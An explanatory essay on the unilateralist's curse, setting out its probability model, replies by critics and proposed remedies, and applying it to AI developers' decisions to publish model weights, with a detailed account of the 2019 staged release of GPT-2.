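# The unilateralist's curse as a guide to AI release and publication decisions

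## What the unilateralist's curse says

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a harmful step too often when any of its well-meaning members can act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, researchers at Oxford University, set out the argument in the working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013) and then in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), an article in *Social Epistemology*. They wrote about group decisions in general, from birthday parties to climate engineering. The argument bears on artificial intelligence because developers repeatedly have to decide whether to release a model or publish a finding that several others could also release or publish.

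Suppose that five laboratories have each trained an AI model of roughly the same ability. Each must decide whether to post its model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, where anyone can download and run them. Publication would help researchers and small companies, but it would also help people who want to commit fraud or break into computers, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Four laboratories conclude that publication would do more harm than good and keep their models private. The fifth considers much the same evidence, concludes that publication would do slightly more good than harm, and publishes. The other four laboratories' restraint then has no effect, because nobody can recall a model that strangers have copied.

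All five laboratories wanted the same thing, and the fifth may have been as careful as the rest. But the highest of their five estimates determined the group's decision, and the highest of several estimates is the most likely to be too high.

Bostrom and colleagues begin with an example in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people build defences, but it could also help others make a devastating weapon. Most of the team think publication is too risky. One member disagrees and mentions the work at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. In another example, twenty nations are each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, one goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost a degree.

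Their best-known historical example is the hydrogen bomb. They say that until the late 1970s only four governments knew how the bomb works, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and decided to print it, because they thought that secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. The US government went to court to stop them. The judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979), counted five countries with the bomb rather than four. In sworn statements, the magazine's editor was convinced that the article would benefit the United States, while the Secretaries of State and Defense were convinced that it would spread thermonuclear weapons. Warren did not think that anyone could build a bomb from the article, but he feared that it might help a medium-sized nation build one sooner.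 After reading all the experts, he also remarked that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" could hold opposite opinions on the matter, as the argument requires.

Warren ruled against the magazine, but the ruling restrained only one of several actors who could publish the secret. Newspapers then printed it, and the government dropped its case, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia.

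Bostrom and colleagues think it is too soon to say whether publication was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin made a mistake when he imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Austin, a landowner, expected them to do little harm, but they ruined large areas of farmland. Many other people could have done the same and had not. In another example, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

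### The model

In the mathematical model, N actors each consider taking the same step. Its true value to the common good is V*, which is positive if the step helps and negative if it harms. Each actor's estimate of that value is V* plus an independent error, and she acts if her estimate is above zero. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x.

Now take a harmful step, so that V* is negative. An actor holds back as long as her error is too small to lift her estimate above zero, which happens with probability F(−V*). The world escapes the step only if all N actors hold back. Because their errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that somebody acts is therefore

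1 − F(−V*)^N.

This chance approaches certainty as N grows. Bostrom and colleagues note one exception in the working paper. If errors have an upper limit and the step's net harm exceeds it, no actor will misjudge the step badly enough to proceed.

For a worked example they let the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A value of −1 then describes a step whose harm is about as large as a typical misjudgement of it. The formula gives these chances that at least one actor goes ahead:

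| Number of actors | V* = −1 | V* = −2 | V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90% | 13% |

For a step with a value of −1, any single actor gets the answer right 84% of the time, but five such actors produce the wrong result more often than the right one. At a value of −3, five actors almost never take the step, and even a hundred take it about one time in eight. So the effect is strongest for mildly harmful steps and for very large groups. Mildly harmful steps also have the largest expected loss when each chance is weighted by the size of the harm. For five actors, that loss is 0.58 at −1, 0.22 at −2 and 0.02 at −3.

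"Mildly" is relative here, because the scale measures harm against the spread of errors in people's estimates. A step that would kill thousands of people counts as mild if informed estimates of its value vary widely enough. If the spread of errors doubles, a step at −2 moves to −1, and the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead rises from 11% to 58%. Armstrong (2016) similarly argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that when the danger is a small chance of an extreme disaster, there is little data, so people rely on theoretical models and reach very different views about what to do. He names future artificial intelligence as a field that combines this kind of risk with new technology and little regulation.

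Errors are much rarer when the step is good. If V* is +1, five actors miss the opportunity only when all five err on the side of caution, about once in ten thousand times. A group that acts on unadjusted judgement will seldom miss a good step, but it will also take harmful ones. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, which says that the pooled judgement of many fairly reliable people tends towards the truth as the group grows. That theorem concerns the average estimate, whereas the curse arises because the highest estimate determines whether the group acts, and that estimate moves away from the truth as more people join.

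The curse arises in the model even though people's estimates are as likely to fall below the truth as above it. If people also lean towards optimism, harmful steps become more common still, but that is a separate problem that would affect a single actor too. A lean towards pessimism may offset the curse, though Bostrom and colleagues suspect this is rare.

### Errors that actors share

Independence is a strong assumption about AI laboratories. Their staff read the same papers, move between the same employers and run similar tests, so if one laboratory overlooks a danger, the others may well miss it too. Bostrom and colleagues concede in a footnote that real actors will have overlapping information, and that allowing for it would make the model far more complicated.

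A simple model splits each actor's error into a part that everyone shares and a part of her own, each with half of the total variance. Each actor alone is exactly as reliable as before. The group's result can be found by holding the shared part fixed, calculating the chance that all five hold back, and averaging over the values that the shared part can take. At V* = −1, the chance that at least one of the five acts is about 41%, compared with 58% when errors are independent. For twenty actors, it falls from 97% to about 65%. If the actors share the whole error, they all make the same choice, so the chance stays at 16% however many there are.

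Counting laboratories therefore overstates the danger when they make similar judgments. Ten companies that rely on the same safety tests may be equivalent to three or four independent judges. But shared errors also weaken the remedies, because colleagues who have made the same mistake cannot correct one another.

### The winner's curse and the spoiler case

The argument is closely related to the winner's curse in auction theory. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces that idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield who wrote in 1971 about bidding for drilling rights. Several companies want the same tract, and the oil under it is worth about the same to each of them. Their experts' estimates scatter around the true value. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner tends to be a company that has overvalued the tract. *On Competitive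 Bidding* modeled the engineers' hypothesis formally, confirmed it and showed that it holds much more generally.

The effect is easy to produce. Thaler describes 48 auctions in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson sold jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8, to business students in Boston. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Winners overpaid on average even though the group guessed too low, because one student's high guess was enough to win an auction.

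Another experiment he reports is more relevant to growing groups. A bidder who faces more rivals should become more careful, since winning against many others is stronger evidence of having guessed too high. John Kagel and Dan Levin found that their subjects instead bid more aggressively in larger groups. The subjects made money in groups of three to five and lost it in groups of six or seven.

Bidders in an auction seek their own profit and bear their own losses, whereas the actors Bostrom and colleagues consider want what is best for everyone, and their mistakes harm everyone. This probably makes it harder for them to learn to avoid the error. An oil company that overpays will see the loss in its accounts, but a laboratory that publishes too readily may never trace the harm back to its decision.

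The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one member of a group can block a step. In this spoiler case, the most pessimistic member decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a Norse myth in which the underworld will release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess does not weep, so Baldr stays in the underworld. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interest explains some vetoes, but others may reflect a sincere belief that the resolution would do harm. If five members can each veto a step worth +1, and their errors are as before, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 58%.

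A laboratory that withholds a model is in the spoiler's position only if its refusal alone keeps the model from the public, which is not the case when a rival can publish something equivalent.

### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues call a situation unilateralist when each member of a group can take or block a step regardless of what the others want. They propose a principle of conformity, which says that people trying to serve the common good in such a situation should act alone less readily than their own judgement suggests, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe several ways to do this, and the principle does not require any particular one.

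The most direct remedy is to share information. If five actors with independent errors pool their estimates and act on the average, the chance of taking a step worth −1 falls from 58% to about 1%. But pooling takes time, the actors may not know of one another, and they often still disagree after sharing all the facts. Sometimes the disputed step is disclosure itself, as with the vaccine researchers, who cannot ask the world whether to reveal their virus without revealing it.

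An actor who cannot talk to the others can still raise her own threshold. A careful bidder estimates what the oil is worth assuming that she has won. Similarly, an actor in a unilateralist situation should estimate what the step is worth assuming that everyone else has declined to take it, since only then does her choice make a difference. The others' refusal is evidence against taking the step. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold assuming that the true values of possible steps and the errors in actors' estimates both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Under these assumptions, a lone actor should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

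If four actors all use the threshold of 1, the chance that a step worth −1 goes ahead falls from 50% to 9%, while a step worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. Armstrong (2012) studied identical actors who share a goal and cannot communicate in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, an addendum to the original argument, and found that once all of them follow the best common rule, none can do better by leaving it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* emphasises that fully rational actors would adopt such a rule unprompted and so escape the curse.

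Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this calculation in practice, because they would have to count the other actors, judge how widely their estimates vary, and put a single number on the value of the step. So they also offer rules that don't require anyone to change their beliefs, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Their deliberately silly example is a rule that the tallest person able to take the step decides for everyone. When the step's true value is −1, this rule would cut the chance that a group of five wrongly takes it from 58% to 16%, the error rate of one person, because the decision would no longer fall to whoever is most enthusiastic.

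A more serious rule is to defer to existing laws or customs that discourage acting alone. After two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for results especially open to misuse. The agreement had no legal force, but journals that followed it may have helped to counter the curse. Law works less well across borders. If every laboratory obeys its own government, the governments become the actors, and the one with the most favorable view of a step is the most likely to permit it.

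Where no suitable institution exists, the actors can create one. American microbiologists did so in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. They decided by consensus, but a majority vote would also work. With five independent actors and a step worth −1, a majority votes for the step only 3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues note that voting can tolerate some correlation between errors, but shared errors do more damage here than they suggest. If half of the error variance is common to all, the majority goes wrong about 11% of the time, which is still far better than the 41% that results when each actor decides alone.

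If the actors cannot hold a vote, each can imagine one and take the step only if she judges that most of those able to take it would be in favour. This rule requires no communication, but it depends on the most optimistic actor realising that she is unusually optimistic, when her own evidence gives her the least reason of anyone to think so.

A vote, whether real or imagined, requires deciding who gets to vote. Bostrom and colleagues see a problem with limiting it to those able to take the step, although these people are often easy to identify. People who thought the step a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it, so a vote among the capable leans towards action. In AI, such a vote would leave out every researcher who declined to build a powerful model because it seemed too dangerous. Millions of people who would feel the effects would also have no vote. But outsiders may lack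 the facts, and in a case like the airborne virus, nobody can safely share them. The working paper suggests that the experts might instead imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the facts. Bostrom and colleagues also consider whether to include a participant who wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They lean towards excluding her but don't settle the matter.

### What the argument assumes

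The argument in its pure form requires that all the actors share a goal, that their errors are independent, that the step has the same value whoever takes it, and that any one of them can take it alone. AI developers meet these conditions to varying degrees, and the consequences depend on which condition fails.

The actors must share a common goal, which is the condition people most often forget. Companies release models to win customers and attract staff, and a company may release a model that it correctly believes to be bad for the world. Neither a good estimate nor advice to distrust one's own estimate prevents that. Bostrom and colleagues note that self-interested actors can harm the common good either because their interests diverge from everyone else's or because they overestimate how much the step will benefit them. Fines or regulation may be the right response when interests diverge.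 The principle of conformity addresses only people who are already trying to do what is good for everyone.

The curse assumes that it does not matter who acts, but this condition can fail. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the curse's name to a race between rival developers of artificial general intelligence. In that model, a developer who believes that its own safety work is better than its rival's has more reason to move first the more it fears a catastrophe, because it would rather not leave the field to the rival. The most frightened developer therefore races hardest. In the model of Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, the most frightened actor holds back and the least frightened one decides. Both models can end in disaster, but because different actors cause it, telling a developer to give more weight to the dangers would help in the Bostrom model and backfire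 in the race.

As the calculation above indicates, shared errors shrink the effect without removing it. The condition that one actor is enough fits parameters posted online, since a single copy can serve the whole world. It fits less well when a company offers a model only through its own servers, because the company can withdraw access if harm appears. Bostrom and colleagues expect the curse to persist in a milder form for reversible steps. Undoing them takes effort, and the damage may come before anyone notices it.

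### The prediction, the judgement and the advice

The argument yields three claims that one can hold against real decisions, and any of them can fail while the others stand.

According to the unilateralist's curse, the least cautious actor able to take a step determines whether it happens. This prediction would be wrong if a more cautious actor, a law or a shared custom prevented the step, or if the actor who took it was no less cautious than the others and only got there first.

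The judgement is that outcomes reached in this way are too often bad. This is much harder to check because it requires estimating what would have happened under restraint, and Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that the historical record favours restraint. A single release, whether harmful or harmless, does not settle the question.

The advice is that actors should defer to the group. This is useful only if it reaches someone who can tell that she is in a unilateralist situation, can identify the group or at least imagine its view, and would have acted differently without the advice.

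In the case of the hydrogen bomb article, the prediction held, since an injunction against one publisher did not stop the others. The judgement is still open. The editors received something close to the advice before they published the article in November 1979. Warren records that the Federation of American Scientists, which counted half of the country's Nobel laureates among its members, urged them to recognise the damage that the article could do.

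## Objections to the argument and the replies

In the model above, each actor trusts her own estimate and ignores what the others' restraint implies. The most developed objection to the argument starts from the expectation that sensible people would do better.

### Rational actors

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, returns to the scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. In this version, publication is equally likely at the outset to be good or bad on balance. Each scientist forms an independent impression of which it is, and these impressions are equally accurate. The scientists all want the same outcome, and one paper is enough to make the discovery public.

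Suppose 15 scientists each have a 75% chance of judging a discovery correctly, and each publishes if her impression is favourable. A harmful discovery then stays secret only if all 15 judge it correctly. The chance of that is 0.75^15, or about 1%, so at least one scientist publishes it about 99% of the time.

A scientist with a favourable impression should ask, like the careful bidder, what publication is worth if the other 14 stay silent. If everybody follows their own impression, the other 14 stay silent only if they all think publication would do harm. Her impression cancels one of theirs, and each of the remaining 13 makes harm three times as likely relative to benefit, so the odds are about 1.6 million to one that she is wrong. She should stay silent, even though nobody has told her anything. Following one's own impression is therefore not an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies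 that no actor can improve on by changing only her own.

But if all 15 reason this way and stay silent whatever they think, their silence carries no information. A scientist with a favourable impression is then 75% confident that publication is good and should publish after all. The post solves this by letting the scientists randomise. Those with an unfavourable impression stay silent, and those with a favourable one publish with a probability that leaves them indifferent between publishing and not. If each wants publication whenever it is more likely than not to be good, that probability is about 15%. The silence of 14 colleagues then triples the odds that publication is harmful, which offsets one favourable impression.

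The mathematics comes from the study of juries. When a jury must be unanimous to convict, any juror can block a conviction, so her vote matters only if all the others vote guilty. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent then has a reason to doubt herself and vote guilty too. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that unanimity can therefore produce high rates of both false convictions and false acquittals, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person may rise with jury size. In the publication case, withholding corresponds to conviction, because it also happens only if everyone chooses it.

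For the 15 scientists, the results are as follows:

| How the scientists decide | A harmful paper appears | A good paper is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own impression | 99% | almost never |
| Each randomises, as in the equilibrium | 43% | 18% |
| One scientist decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

When scientists are rational, a harmful paper is no longer almost certain to be published, but it still is more than 40% of the time. Rational scientists also suppress good papers that naive scientists would have published. Enlarging the group hardly helps, because as it grows without limit, the chance of publishing a harmful paper approaches about 42% and the chance of suppressing a good one approaches about 19%.

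These limits depend heavily on the other assumptions. They fall to 24% and 8% if impressions are 90% accurate. If accuracy stays at 75% but each scientist wants to be 70% sure before publishing, harmful papers fall to 12%, but 69% of good ones are lost. The post concludes that Bostrom and colleagues may have been too generous in saying that sufficiently rational actors escape the curse.

In the third row of the table, 15 rational scientists who cannot communicate do worse than one scientist deciding for everybody. Averaged over good and bad discoveries, the group is wrong about 30% of the time and the single scientist 25%. Armstrong remarked in his 2012 note that identical actors could plausibly do better if somebody assigned them different roles, as the rule that the tallest person decides does. The group does worse partly because the scientists' impressions are either favourable or unfavourable,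 with no degrees. In the original model, estimates vary in strength, so an actor can act only on unusually strong evidence instead of tossing a coin, and the best common threshold does slightly better than letting the tallest person decide.

So the objection corrects a common overstatement, since the curse affects only people who act on their first judgement, but it doesn't weaken the case for consultation. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result applies only to unanimity. Under any rule that requires a fixed share of votes short of unanimity, errors disappear as the jury grows. Even unanimity can work if the jurors talk first, or if a split jury leads to a new trial rather than an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) identified general conditions under which, with such changes, honest voting is an equilibrium and unanimity performs better than any other rule. The equivalent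 for the scientists would be to agree that anyone who favours publication will call a meeting instead of publishing.

### How people behave in practice

The evidence is mixed on whether real people reason about the case in which their choice is decisive. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2000 study by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, in which individual jurors did respond to the odd incentives of unanimity, though theory predicted the verdicts of whole juries less well. It also cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues that found impressively rational bidding by firms in federal auctions. The firms did better than the business students did with the jars of coins, but people who decide whether to publish something dangerous rarely get the practice and feedback that such firms get.

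In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) report a more direct test, with eight experiments on 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies on 847. Some presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges. In others, members of the public played games for money. In each, everyone able to force an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

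People often forced the event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. They also disliked the thought of being solely responsible for a bad result, so they sometimes held back from a step that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. Fear of responsibility reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

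One of the games shows how little people adjust to the size of the group. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each player gets a private clue with a stated reliability and decides in advance how reliable a clue must be before she will insist on B. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava rebuilt the game as a computer simulation and fitted it to the data of Lewis and colleagues. In the simulation's low-stakes setting, players in a group of three demand a reliability of about 76% on average, which is almost exactly the best level for a group of that size. In a group of fifty they demand about 77%, but the best level is about 97%. When the prize is in A, a group of fifty who all used 77% would wrongly open B more than nine times in ten, compared with about one time in twenty if they all used 97%.

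The simulated players are also somewhat more careful when the prize is a dollar than when it is a cent, although the stakes don't affect the best strategy. People seem to respond to how much a mistake would matter but barely to how many others could make it. If so, a few laboratories that each know they have something dangerous may come closer to the right level of caution than thousands of programmers who could each post the same file.

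*Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) models players who learn from events they observe but neglect the information in hypothetical ones. On this account, an actor deciding in private will learn too little from the other actors' refusal, because she has to imagine it. She would learn more from hearing that four other laboratories had considered the same release and decided against it. Announcing a decision not to release may therefore do more good than explaining the unilateralist's curse.

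Without such announcements, it is hard to tell whether the others have rejected the step or never thought of it. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay addressed to people who campaign for the moral standing of AI systems, recommends asking how likely it is that nobody else has had the idea and, if somebody has, why nobody has acted on it. The essay also recommends checking for errors. If ten organisations each misjudge a hard question 10% of the time, all ten will avoid a harmful step only about 35% of the time. If scrutiny by insiders and outsiders cuts each organisation's error rate to 3%, that figure rises to about 74%.

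The essay also notes that the problem remains when no organisation can act alone. If any two of the ten can take the step together, the chance that at least two misjudge it is still 26% at the original error rate, compared with 65% when one is enough.

### The record of lone dissenters

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved and whose institutions tried to stop them. The working paper admits that the principle of conformity could be taken to mean that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth moves round the Sun, and it calls this implication embarrassing. The 2016 article keeps the objection but omits the Galileo example.

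*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, builds on the concession. It adds the examples of Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a nuclear alarm to be false. The post argues that many forces already hold such people back, including the urge to conform, loyalty to friends, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things, and that a general rule of deference would add another. It grants that caution is warranted in fields such as weapons technology, but argues that people there already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the problem. It concludes that those who want restraint should argue from specific harms.

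Several of these examples lie outside the argument, which concerns people who share aims but may misjudge how to achieve them. Slaveholders did not share Tubman's aims. One commenter on the post makes a similar point about Galileo and the Church, which in his view disagreed about what was good. Semmelweis is a better example, because other doctors also wanted their patients to live. But if he had been wrong, the hospitals would only have lost some time to handwashing.

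A list of good deeds by lone actors is compatible with the model, in which a group that acts on unadjusted judgement takes nearly every good step along with many bad ones. If the four actors from the previous section each raise their threshold to 1, then of every 100 steps worth −1 they prevent about 41 that would otherwise have gone ahead, and of every 100 steps worth +1 they lose about 6. The higher threshold therefore does more good than harm unless good steps outnumber equally large bad ones by more than six to one. Someone who thinks the ratio has been higher than that in science and invention can accept the mathematics and still want a much lower threshold there.

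Bostrom and colleagues first suggest that the favourable record may be an illusion, because lone actors may have succeeded less often than they failed, but with larger and more memorable results. They then offer two ways the principle could be sound even if the record is as good as it looks.

One reply is that people who defied authority in the name of knowledge may have been lucky, as a gambler who is irrationally sure of a dice roll may still win. Such luck should run out over centuries of separate bets, but the working paper answers that the bets may not have been separate. These people may all have been betting that science and innovation would turn out well. If humanity made one very large bet and won, the long run of successes is weak evidence that the odds were good. On this account, people should start deferring more now. The reply is weak because almost any record of success would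 be compatible with it, which also makes it hard to refute.

Alternatively, the curse may have offset an opposite bias. Scholars of earlier ages may have deferred far too much to authority, in which case a bias towards acting alone would have moved them closer to the right balance. The implication for today depends on whether that deference survives. If it has gone, the principle removes the one remaining bias. If it persists, removing the curse alone could make matters worse, which Bostrom and colleagues compare to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. They would prefer to correct both biases together, if possible.

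They suspect that the old deference has mostly disappeared from science, because scientists now win prizes and reputations for being original and first. The pressures listed in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* would instead encourage deference. Neither side has measured these effects. Both may be right, since a researcher can be eager to publish first and still be afraid to contradict her employer. The 2016 article keeps the reply about deference and drops the one about luck, so its defence against the historical objection rests on a factual claim that nobody has checked.

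Commenters on the post disagreed about whether the past is a guide to future technologies. One argued that the inventor of the machine gun only hastened an invention that others would soon have made, whereas some coming technologies could end human history or secure humanity's future. Others answered that every age has thought its own inventions exceptional.

### Where institutions already catch mistakes

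In his 2016 response, Armstrong accepts the argument and asks where it matters. He doubts that a single city would cool the planet over the objections of the rest of the world. Countries have long dealt with pollution through tedious negotiations that end when every powerful party at least grudgingly accepts the result, and negotiating would make them share their estimates.

Many institutions go further and make use of individual error. Suppose a researcher screening molecules by computer finds one that might treat malaria but may have side effects. Many competitors are doing the same work, so she is in a unilateralist situation. Armstrong thinks she should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because drug development has many later stages designed to find side effects. Similarly, an entrepreneur who backs an idea that everyone else thinks worthless is probably wrong, but a market economy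 benefits from having many such entrepreneurs. According to the essay on digital minds, acting alone can also be good on balance when the harm is small and easy to reverse, or when the actor bears the harm and everybody shares the benefits.

This seems to answer the historical objection better than luck does. Many admired dissenters made claims that others could examine and reject before much depended on them. The curse is dangerous when there is no such later check, and Armstrong identifies three kinds of case: small chances of extreme disaster, areas that governments regulate badly, and new technologies. His example of bad regulation is leaded petrol. Governments in the 1920s could not control pollution effectively, so nothing protected the public from the designer's misjudgement, and the designer should have been much more careful.

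He also thought that a large technology company has more reason to worry about the curse than a small one. A large company can bring a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to undo a popular mistake, whereas they can still restrain a small company later. This distinction doesn't hold for models whose parameters anyone can download, because a small laboratory can reach as many people as a large one, and no regulator can recall the copies.

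Armstrong explicitly excluded the AI of 2016 from his warning about future systems, but his test does not depend on the date. His test is whether anything would catch the mistake after release, and that can differ between two models released in the same month.

### Whose agreement counts

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers to the press, revealing a secret government study that showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought a leak would not serve the common good. If Ellsberg had followed the outcome of an imagined vote among everyone able to leak the papers, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues concede that this looks like the wrong result.

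They reply that the vote need not be confined to people who can act. Many members of the public, and opponents of the war around the world, might have voted for disclosure. The 2016 article suggests that outsiders could be included because they may be competent to judge the step or because it may affect them. These two criteria can produce very different electorates. For a dangerous result in virology, the first would give a vote to a few thousand specialists and the second to everyone alive.

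This reply reconciles the principle with Ellsberg's leak but weakens it as advice, because an actor who chooses the group whose views count after making up her mind can usually find one that agrees with her. For example, a laboratory could justify releasing a model by counting the people who would use it, or withholding it by counting the people criminals might use it against. The principle can restrain an actor only if the group is fixed beforehand, and Bostrom and colleagues leave open how to do that.

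How people came to be able to act can bias a vote among them. Officials receive a security clearance partly because they can be trusted to keep secrets, so a vote among Ellsberg's colleagues would lean towards silence. The AI developers able to act are also a selected group, but in a way that makes their vote lean towards release.

The number of people who hold a view also misleads when many of them took it from one source. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines that 90% of a population follow a single guru, while the other 10% follow many different teachers who all think the guru is wrong. The majority is repeating one person's opinion, and the minority may have the better evidence. He proposes that people form their views independently and act on them together, which is close to the original advice to comply in action and defy in thought.

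Another commenter points out that many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers described. Their silence was weaker evidence about the public good than the silence of disinterested colleagues would have been. This is a fair reason to give their silence less weight, but almost any dissenter can find a reason to question the motives of those who disagree. The dissenter's own judgement may also deserve less weight. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* observes that actors differ in reliability and in willingness to take risks. Those with the worst judgement will act alone most often, and they will probably also act less competently than others would have.

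The working paper raises another worry, which the 2016 article omits. Suppose that several mafia bosses have formed a cartel that any of them can destroy by leaving. The public is safer if each boss leaves as soon as it suits him, and deferring to the group would keep the cartel together. Strictly, the principle does not apply to the bosses, who are not trying to serve the common good. But Bostrom and colleagues accept that helping powerful groups coordinate can make them more powerful. An agreement among a few AI developers to release nothing without majority consent could prevent some harmful releases. It would also let those developers decide which models everyone else may use, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a refusal protected the public or the members.

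## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

An early test of these ideas in AI came in 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish it in full. Several groups that could have published an equivalent also chose to wait, but two students published one six months after the announcement.

### What OpenAI withheld

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, and by doing this repeatedly it can continue any passage a user types in. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages and built four versions, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. When its staff typed in two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the largest version continued them as a news report that included a biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. OpenAI often needed several attempts to get a passage that good, but it considered the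 quality unprecedented.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It published a paper, some code and the smallest version of the model. It withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse and spam.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It hoped that withholding its own version would limit how many could do so at first and give the field time for discussion. OpenAI was in effect describing a unilateralist situation in which it had been the first to decline to publish.

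The fullest account of what happened next is Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, many of them under pseudonyms. A senior member of OpenAI, whom he calls Cameron, remembered sitting in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and being startled by how good it had become. Fear of misuse was one motive for the staged release. Staff also expected later models to be more dangerous, and they wanted to start changing the field's publishing habits before it mattered. After Google researchers mentioned long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a related model in January 2019, Cameron and his colleagues concluded that others would soon be discussing the same ability, and they wanted to frame the discussion first.

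Many researchers thought the staged release was a publicity stunt. One mocked the idea that a 0.8-point improvement over the previous record on a standard test had made GPT-2 dangerous. The online magazine The Gradient ran essays on both sides, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) set out the case for release at length, then wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model. Informed people's estimates of the value of publication therefore varied widely, which is when the curse is strongest.

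In May, OpenAI began to describe its policy as staged release, meaning that it would publish larger and larger versions while watching for harm. The year went as follows:

| 2019 | OpenAI | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| February | Releases 124 million parameters | |
| May | Releases 355 million | Hugging Face says it will wait; Grover's authors publish all but their largest text generators |
| June | | Connor Leahy announces a replication, then decides not to publish it |
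| August | Releases 774 million | AI21 and NVIDIA hold back their largest models; two students publish OpenGPT-2, with 1.5 billion |
| September | | Salesforce publishes CTRL, with 1.6 billion; Grover's authors publish their largest model |
| November | Releases 1.5 billion on the 5th, ending the process | |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later corrected them.)

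### The groups that waited

Hugging Face, which was then building a conversational AI, trained its own version of GPT-2 soon after the announcement. In May it promised not to release a larger model until OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that releasing one would have been unfair to OpenAI, from which the company had borrowed so much, and that they expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway.

AI21, an Israeli company, thought that people were exaggerating the danger of fake news and doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. It nevertheless released only a model about the size of those already public, out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that most AI models run on, trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the training code but not the model. Cameron thought NVIDIA withheld the model because it feared bad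 publicity. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard also trained a model nearly as large as GPT-2 and did not publish it.

AI21 seems to have thought publication would do more good than harm, but it held back. This is almost exactly what Bostrom and colleagues meant by complying in action while defying in thought. Hugging Face held back out of courtesy and convenience. The group was more restrained than its members' opinions would suggest, though nobody had calculated a threshold for publishing.

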